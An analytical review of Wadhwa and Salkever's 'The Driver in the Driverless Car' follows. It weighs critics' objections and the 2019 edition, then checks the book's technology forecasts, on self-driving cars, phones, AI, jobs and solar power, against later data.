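Warwick counts Wadhwa's many reservations, but an author can have reservations about nearly every technology and still want nearly all of them to go ahead. Warwick's own account of the politics suggests that Wadhwa often wants them to go ahead. In that account, the informed public Wadhwa hopes for would press politicians for the laws "necessary to permit the widespread use" of some technologies, including state laws that allow driverless vehicles on the roads.

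### Crossman's case against the book

On August 28, 2017, C. Hollis Crossman posted a long Goodreads review advising people to avoid the book. Crossman accuses Wadhwa and Salkever of applying the three questions "willy-nilly", which lets Wadhwa change the subject when an answer becomes difficult. The charge is half right. Wadhwa and Salkever do raise the questions outside the parts of the book devoted to them, but they have to if readers are to get all three answers about a technology. In the part on equal benefit, for example, they fully answer the question of risks and rewards for telemedicine. Gale reports that they weigh the better and cheaper care it could bring against lost privacy and confused patients, and decide that the benefits are greater. But the book has no routine that requires such answers, so readers cannot easily tell whether Wadhwa has left a question out because it doesn't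 matter or because he has no answer.

Crossman then criticizes the page-and-a-half conclusion, "So Will It Be Star Trek or Mad Max?", saying that Wadhwa never considers the second possibility. Wadhwa instead predicts that humanity will "rise to the occasion and uplift itself because it always has".

Crossman's criticism is unfair to the book as a whole. Wadhwa and Salkever wrote in the 2017 introduction that "either could come true", and described how progress could be undone. But Crossman is right about the conclusion, and the introduction makes the conclusion's last-minute confidence look worse. In the introduction, Wadhwa recalls that Europe lost much of Rome's knowledge after the empire fell. If that can happen, humanity has not always risen to the occasion. Wadhwa could answer that Europe recovered, but the recovery took centuries and came too late for the people who lived through the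 collapse.

Crossman doubts that either *Star Trek* or *Mad Max* is the right picture of the future, and proposes *Battlestar Galactica* and *V* instead. Crossman doesn't explain the choice, but in the first series robots built by humans nearly exterminate them, and in the second, aliens arrive with gifts and turn out to be predators. In both, people welcome something useful and discover too late that it is dangerous. *Mad Max*, where society has visibly collapsed, leaves out that danger.

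Crossman's deepest objection in the review is that Wadhwa assumes technological progress is always good. Crossman writes that for Wadhwa, technology has no "teleological context", meaning no larger purpose by which to judge it, because technology is itself the purpose. On this reading, Wadhwa and Salkever worry only about side effects and what scientists do not yet know.

The introduction contradicts the stronger version of this claim. Wadhwa asks how people can decide whether an innovation "is worth the sacrifice", and says that even the very poor could help decide whether to ban some technologies. He warns that most people, and the environment, may get only the "backlash" of technologies designed to benefit a few. Machines that work properly can cause these harms. A self-driving truck that works perfectly still puts its driver out of work, and a company that uses it to cut wages is using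 it as intended. Wadhwa had also called for a moratorium on germline editing two years before Crossman's review.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Wadhwa says that technology "will surely create upheaval", and he told the Carnegie Council that nobody can stop it. The chapter title *If Change Is Always the Answer, What Are the Questions?* also takes change as given. He allows people to refuse a particular technology, but he never seriously considers whether a society might reasonably want fewer new technologies, or want them later. All three questions leave out the preference for a settled way of life.

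Crossman also thinks Wadhwa is naive about people. Wadhwa and Salkever hope that those who no longer have to work or drive will turn to learning and the arts. Crossman answers that average people given smartphones buy things, look at pornography and play meaningless games. He offers no data for this, and how people use a phone after a day's work may not predict how they would live without work. But Wadhwa has no data either, and his introduction lists isolation, distraction and "cognitive and emotional overload" among technology's consequences, so it is odd to expect more of the same technology to lead people to learning and the arts.

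Wadhwa and Salkever do hedge this hope. They say that society "can" develop new values and "perhaps" reward teaching and music, and they admit in *How Change Will Affect Us Personally and Why Our Choices Matter* that the same life of plenty is also one of mass unemployment. Crossman's harder criticism is that Wadhwa asks whether people will be content once robots have their jobs, but neither answers nor suggests anything else that would make their lives meaningful. An income would not solve that problem. Wadhwa and Salkever's next book, *Your Happiness Was Hacked* (2018), is about how technology captures people's attention and makes them unhappy, so they evidently came to share some of Crossman's worry about smartphones.

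Wadhwa predicts that "we will all be biohackers and amateur geneticists" who understand how their genes work. Crossman replies in the review that people often benefit from things they don't understand, and will probably treat gene therapy the same way. This matters for the book's politics because Wadhwa relies on informed citizens to instruct their legislators.

Crossman has another good objection about the Internet of Things. Wadhwa expects heart monitors in watches and breathing monitors in children's pajamas. Crossman fears that constant measurement will make people neurotic, as every movement becomes "an accusation against our lifestyle choices". The better regulation Wadhwa wants would not prevent this, because it could happen even to someone who chose a bathroom scale, set it up and kept its data at home.

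Crossman is less persuasive on obesity. Wadhwa calls it a mystery that obesity is so hard to fight, and Crossman answers that Cheetos and Netflix are more fun than vegetables and push-ups. But snacks and television were also fun in 1970, when far fewer Americans were obese. The review ends by pointing out a clear error, Wadhwa's description of Singapore as "a small, landlocked island".

### What the ratings show

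By March 23, 2026, 498 Goodreads members had rated the book by Wadhwa and Salkever.

| Rating | Readers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 stars | 107 | 21% |
| 4 stars | 178 | 36% |
| 3 stars | 161 | 32% |
| 2 stars | 39 | 8% |
| 1 star | 13 | 3% |

The average Goodreads rating is about 3.7. Well over half the raters gave four or five stars, and only about one in ten gave one or two, so Crossman's hostility was unusual. The ratings can't show whether Crossman was wrong, because people choose which books to read and rate, and a star rating doesn't record what they liked. One satisfied reader, Stephen, finished the book in two days in November 2017 and called it a "fascinating summary" of the changes coming soon. A reader can value the book as a summary of new technology without deciding whether the three questions work. Goodreads also pools the ratings for different editions, so the total can't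 show whether readers preferred the revised text.

### The 2019 edition

*The Driver in the Driverless Car, 2nd Edition* (Wadhwa and Salkever, 2019) came out in June 2019 with updates throughout and a new chapter on quantum computing. The subtitle changed from *How Our Technology Choices Will Create the Future* to *How Your Technology Choices Create the Future*. "Your" suits the argument less well, though it may sell more copies, because the introduction still says that people will choose "jointly" and many of the choices are beyond any single reader. Salkever became a full co-author, and Wadhwa wrote that the book "is as much his as it is mine".

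The new chapter is nine pages long. In O'Reilly's online extract, *Quantum Computing and the Next Frontier*, Wadhwa and Salkever write that entanglement lets two particles "coordinate their properties instantly even across a galaxy". They suggest thinking of wormholes or Star Trek transporters. This is misleading because, although measurements on entangled particles match in ways that classical physics cannot explain, nobody can use entanglement to send an object or a message faster than light.

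Quantum computing belongs in the book because of its risks to security. Much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages relies on calculations that ordinary computers cannot reverse in any practical time, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. A big enough quantum computer could reverse them quickly. (The publisher's description promises "vastly increased processing times", but faster computers reduce processing times.) The chapter is in Part Four, on autonomy and dependence, although its subject is plainly a matter of risks and rewards. O'Reilly's *Index* also lists AI applications on the chapter's last two pages, far from the AI chapter in Part Two. The added chapter is therefore another example of Crossman's point that questions and topics stray.

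Two of the older chapters had become outdated. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and that November He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. According to the publisher's synopsis, the new edition reexamines driverless cars "in the wake of Uber deaths" and discusses the use of CRISPR on human embryos. The plural "deaths" is a mistake if it refers to Uber's self-driving cars, which killed one person.

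The self-driving chapter nevertheless opens cheerfully. The extract in O'Reilly's *Your Own Private Driver* starts with a children's book about a car that has a swimming pool and makes milk shakes, followed by the claim that "our robot drivers are here". In the 2019 introduction, Wadhwa and Salkever kept the claim that robots drive "with greater skill than humans" on highways, and the question of how society will handle software faults that kill people. To their credit, they had asked that question before Herzberg's death. Most of the introduction's changes are small. Wadhwa and Salkever now write that driverless cars threaten the jobs of millions of "people" rather than "Americans", and Wadhwa now has the HealthCube as well as the phone with heart sensors that he described in 2017. The warnings and the professed optimism were both in the 2017 text, so neither was a response to critics.

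The updates make the risks more concrete, which partly answers readers who found the book too optimistic. They do less to answer Crossman's main objection. A car that hits a pedestrian and an experiment that recklessly edits embryos are both cases of technology going wrong, but Crossman wanted Wadhwa to ask whether people should always want the technology even when it works. The second edition also keeps the three questions and the original four-part plan. Its conclusion has the same title and takes up at most two pages (211–212).

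## What became of the book's predictions

Few of the forecasts in *The Driver in the Driverless Car* have dates. Wadhwa was more specific in interviews, especially in Big Think's long video *What Will Your Life Be Like in 2027?*. The video is undated, but in it Wadhwa says that an AlphaGo program that taught itself to play Go is a few weeks old. DeepMind announced that program in October 2017.

| Forecast | Where he made it | Due | Result |
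|---|---|---|---|
| Solar competes with fossil fuels on price | Article, 2015 | 2020 | Right |
| Fully self-driving cars | Interview | 2019–2021 | First service on time, wide use late |
| Phones like a 2017 iPhone for under $30 | Book | 2022 | Wrong |
| Self-driving trucks | Video | About 2022 | About three years late |
| Phones outcompute the brain | Book | 2023 | Wrong on most estimates |
| Self-driving electric cars for $15,000–$20,000 | Video | 2025 | Right on price in China, wrong on self-driving |
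| A $10,000 household robot | Video | 2025–2027 | Behind schedule |
| Tens of millions unemployed | Video | 2027–2032 | No sign yet |
| Solar equals the world's 2017 energy demand | Book | 2029 | Far behind |
| AI solves old problems in mathematics | Book | None | Right |

### Self-driving cars

In September 2017 Wadhwa told the Carnegie Council that cars would be "fully autonomous in the next two, three, or four years." Within that period, in October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo grew out of the Google project whose car Wadhwa had seen in Mountain View.

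In reply to Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that a real robotaxi must have no safety driver, take paying members of the public where they choose, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. No trial met the first condition when he wrote. Waymo's Phoenix service later met all three, so Wadhwa was right in a narrow sense. But he was talking about a change big enough to put millions of drivers out of work, and Waymo's service covered only part of one metropolitan area. Others made the same mistake. Brooks (2023) checked industry executives' forecasts from March 2017 and found that every one whose date had passed was wrong.

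Waymo's service is now much bigger. It carries passengers in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and its cars cover 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). It provided 14 million rides in 2025, or about 269,000 a week (Curry, 2025, *Waymo Accelerates*). By March 2026 it was selling 500,000 a week and aiming for a million before the end of the year (Sherwood News, 2026, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). In California alone it provided a record 1,528,823 rides in September.

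Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. Its rides more than tripled in 2025. If its mileage tripled every year, Waymo would need almost nine years to match all the driving Americans do today.

Waymo probably won't keep that up, because a robotaxi company has to buy cars, maintain them and hire remote operators, whereas Uber could enter a new city with an app and other people's cars. Waymo had just over 3,000 cars in December 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

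The safety forecast has held up better. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than human drivers would have had, and two injury claims, 92% fewer. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analyzed Waymo's data on 96 million miles for the New York Times in December 2025, found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

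Wadhwa and Salkever expected driverless cars to reduce deaths as well as accidents, but there is still little evidence about deaths. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over the 171 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, which is too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer. The national rate also includes roads unlike the city streets where Waymo operates.

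An extract from the book in *Disruptive tech* (Wadhwa and Salkever, 2017) predicts that driverless cars will remove a third to half of the vehicles on a city's streets. This forecast also looks doubtful. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from the state regulator's data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so moving one customer one mile takes almost two miles of driving. Such a fleet could replace many parked cars and still make traffic worse, unless strangers share rides.

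The book also predicts cars that travel at 200 miles an hour, guided by sensors in the road. Warwick asked who would pay to install sensors along the 381 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles. History supports Warwick's doubt. The roboticist Hod Lipson told Columbia Magazine that carmakers were already talking about smart highways in the 1930s, and that the idea failed because it cost too much per mile. Engineers later succeeded by putting the sensors in the car. Energy use is another problem, because air resistance grows with the square of speed. A car would use about nine times as much energy per mile to push through the air at 200 miles an hour as at 65.

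In the video, Wadhwa also imagined self-driving electric cars for $15,000 to $20,000 in 2025. The price part came true in China, where BYD's electric Seagull sold that year for under $10,000 with an official range of about 190 miles. It has driver assistance, but a person still has to drive it.

Wadhwa thought self-driving trucks were "very likely in the next five years or so" and feared for the jobs of three million truck drivers. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million heavy-truck driving jobs in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024, and expects 4% growth over the following decade.

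In the Carnegie Council interview, Wadhwa also predicted that Nitin Gadkari, the Indian minister who had refused to allow driverless cars, would be "jobless before he knows it". Gadkari repeated the refusal in December 2023 and was reappointed in June 2024.

### Cheap phones and the human brain

Wadhwa and Salkever predicted that within five years, phones as powerful as the iPhones of 2017 would cost less than $30. Their own formula gives a higher price. A doubling every eighteen months makes 3.3 doublings in five years, which cuts a price to about a tenth. That would bring the iPhone 7, which launched at $649, down to about $64, and the cheapest model, the $399 SE, to about $40. Moore's Law also applies only to the chips, and the price of a phone includes a screen, a battery, a radio and assembly.

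In late 2021 the Indian company Jio launched a phone for poor first-time buyers. It cost about $87 and had a much slower chip than an iPhone. In October 2025 GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, was still asking manufacturers for a basic 4G phone at $30 to $40.

The book's boldest dated claim is that by 2023 smartphones would have more computing power than human brains. Wadhwa and Salkever add that this "wasn't a typo" and that the iPhone 11 or 12 would do it. (Those phones came out in 2019 and 2020. The 2023 model was the iPhone 15.)

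Computing power that doubles every eighteen months would double four times between 2017 and 2023, growing by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. At the two-year pace that chips have kept, the factor is 8. For the forecast to work at the eighteen-month pace, a 2017 phone must already have had a sixteenth of the brain's computing power, and Wadhwa and Salkever give no figure for the brain in the passage.

Apple rated the part of the 2017 iPhone X that runs neural networks at 600 billion operations a second. The predicted 16-fold increase would have brought that to about ten trillion. Apple rated the same part of the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion, 58 times the 2017 figure, although it may not have counted the same kind of operation both times. Outside estimates for the phones' graphics processors suggest growth closer to fivefold. The prediction falls between these two growth figures, so it was a reasonable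 guess.

The difficulty is that estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith gave a likely range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and judged 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in 2005. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating every neuron's electrical spikes would take about 10¹⁸, and that more detailed simulations would take far more.

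| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | 2017 phone × 16 | Actual 2023 phone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 96% | 350% |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | 1% | 3.5% |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 0.01% | 0.035% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0035% |

The forecast is correct only at the very bottom of the range. It fails badly on the figure of 10¹⁶ from Kurzweil, whose law Wadhwa and Salkever were applying. A 2017 phone needed 14 more doublings to reach that figure. At eighteen months per doubling, that would take until 2038.

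The power of a phone's own chip also turned out not to matter much for what the phone can do, because people now use their phones to talk to AI systems that run in data centers.

### Talking machines, robots and mathematics

Wadhwa and Salkever cautioned in a footnote that a powerful phone would not replace a brain. No machine had yet passed a Turing test, in which a computer tries to make a person believe it is human, and robots could not fold a basket of laundry.

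Both statements are out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program simultaneously, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. The test measures how well a program imitates casual conversation, which is less than the "language, logic, navigation, and simple problem solving" described in the footnote as expected of every human.

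In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes, but that is only part of a housekeeper's work. In a Big Think video, Wadhwa said he would not be surprised to order Rosie, the robot maid from *The Jetsons*, for about $10,000 in 2025 or 2027. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot called NEO at $20,000, twice Wadhwa's price, and planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Wadhwa's prediction runs to the end of 2027.

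He also predicted that a talking assistant like Samantha in the film *Her* would exist within seven to ten years. Software that can hold a spoken conversation became available within that period.

In their best forecast, which Teruel quotes and which had no date, Wadhwa and Salkever write that computers will ultimately "reason creatively to solve problems in mathematics and physics that have bedeviled humans." On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent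 checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Readers noticed other misses much earlier. Pablo María Fernández, reviewing the book on Goodreads in February 2021, found its forecasts for 2020 far from fulfilled. He wrote that, according to the chapter on drones, Amazon parcels and pizza should already have been arriving by air. He and another reviewer also pointed out that hospitals had largely given up on IBM's Watson, one of the book's examples of AI in medicine.

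### Jobs

Wadhwa and Salkever told Blogcritics that tens of millions of jobs would be lost, but they gave no date. In the video, Wadhwa worried about tens of millions of people being unemployed in the next ten or fifteen years, and perhaps in as little as five.

The five-year version of the prediction was wrong. American unemployment was 4.4% both in April 2017, when the book came out, and in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. American payrolls grew by about 12 million jobs over the same period.

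The longer-term prediction is still open, though there are early signs of trouble for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole labor market that autumn and found no clear disruption. Both findings could be right, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. In November 2025, according to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, thought mass unemployment was very likely but still to come.

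Gies Business (2026) compares forecasts about AI and jobs with early forecasts about self-driving cars, and expects people to stay in charge for longer than predicted because the final handoff to machines is the hard part. The record of self-driving cars fits that view up to about 2023. But the handoff happened in Phoenix, and Waymo's business then grew quickly, so the comparison is not very reassuring about jobs over a forty-year career.

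Wadhwa also contradicted his own book on which jobs automation would eliminate. He told the Carnegie Council that robots would soon be flipping hamburgers and taking orders at McDonald's. Yet one of the extracts in *Disruptive tech* calls it unlikely that food-service jobs "will succumb to automation", because being able to automate a job doesn't make it sensible to do so. The book's prediction has been the correct one so far, as American restaurants and bars employ slightly more people than they did in 2017.

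### Energy

Wadhwa's energy forecast is older than the book. Physics Today's *The coming era of unlimited and free clean energy* (2014) discusses the newspaper column in which he first made it. By 2017 he was telling the Carnegie Council that energy would be "almost free".

Wadhwa wrote in 2015 that solar power would compete with fossil fuels on price by 2020, and it did. In 2020, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, while electricity from new fossil-fuel plants cost 5.5 to 14.8 cents. By 2024, solar had fallen to 4.3 cents.

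In the video, Wadhwa imagined that by about 2030 solar power would cost a sixteenth or a thirtieth of what it did in 2017. The 2017 cost was around 10 cents, so a sixteenth would be about 0.6 cents. In seven years the cost has a little more than halved, and it is still a long way from free.

Electricity has not become cheaper for American households. The average home paid about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017 and about 17 cents in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration, an increase roughly in line with inflation. Bills also cover power lines, backup and repairs, which don't get cheaper when solar panels do.

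He was even further off on the quantity of solar power. Vakanski (2015), in *Unlimited and Free Clean Energy*, sets out the reasoning. If solar supplies 1% of the world's power and doubles every two years, it will pass 100% after seven doublings, or 14 years. In August 2025, a Goodreads reader reported that the book predicted solar would meet the world's total 2017 energy demand within 12 years. The reader stressed that this included all energy, even oil, and seemed to doubt that it would happen in the 3.5 years remaining.

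In the video Wadhwa says solar is "about six doublings away" from meeting all the earth's energy needs. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, so he must have started from about 1.6%. Solar supplied about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2017, according to the research group Ember. But most of the energy people use is fuel for vehicles, heating and factories. Solar's share of all energy consumed that year was about 0.4%, which is eight doublings away from 100%.

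Solar has also taken longer than two years to double. Its share of the world's electricity doubled twice in seven years, reaching 6.9% in 2024. At that pace it would supply all the world's electricity in the late 2030s. In 2024 solar plants produced about 2% of the energy the world consumed in 2017, so they would have to produce around fifty times as much by 2029 for the book to be right.

Wadhwa and Salkever also predicted that cheap power would bring almost unlimited food within five or ten years, from indoor farms growing crops in stacked layers under LED lights. Two of the best-funded American companies that tried this failed, and electricity was one of their biggest costs. Bowery Farming closed in November 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

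### Why the dates were wrong

Wadhwa was mostly right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. His forecasts about software were the most accurate, while technologies that needed a factory, a power grid or a fleet of cars came later than he predicted.

Slow growth explains only some of this. The forecasts about the brain and solar power had bad starting points, because Wadhwa and Salkever gave no figure for the brain and Wadhwa mistook a share of electricity for a share of energy. Starting with a figure that is wrong by a factor of four puts an exponential forecast off by only two doublings, but two doublings of solar power have lately taken seven years, and published estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. The forecasts of a $30 phone and free electricity had a different flaw. In both, Wadhwa applied the falling price of one part to the whole product.

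Wadhwa returned to these subjects in a September 2024 column for Fortune, *The future is charging at us* (Wadhwa, 2024). He calls a world dominated by self-driving cars "an imminent reality", expects robot housekeepers to be as common as dishwashers "in the coming years", and looks forward to "nearly free energy". He cites *The Driver in the Driverless Car* for its warnings about privacy, security and employment, but does not mention the book's predicted dates that had already passed.

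Wadhwa changed his mind about doctors. In 2017 he told the Carnegie Council that robots would be able to do a doctor's job, but in 2024 he wrote that AI would "augment" doctors. In both years, his evidence for flying taxis was that the Chinese company EHang was testing one in Dubai.
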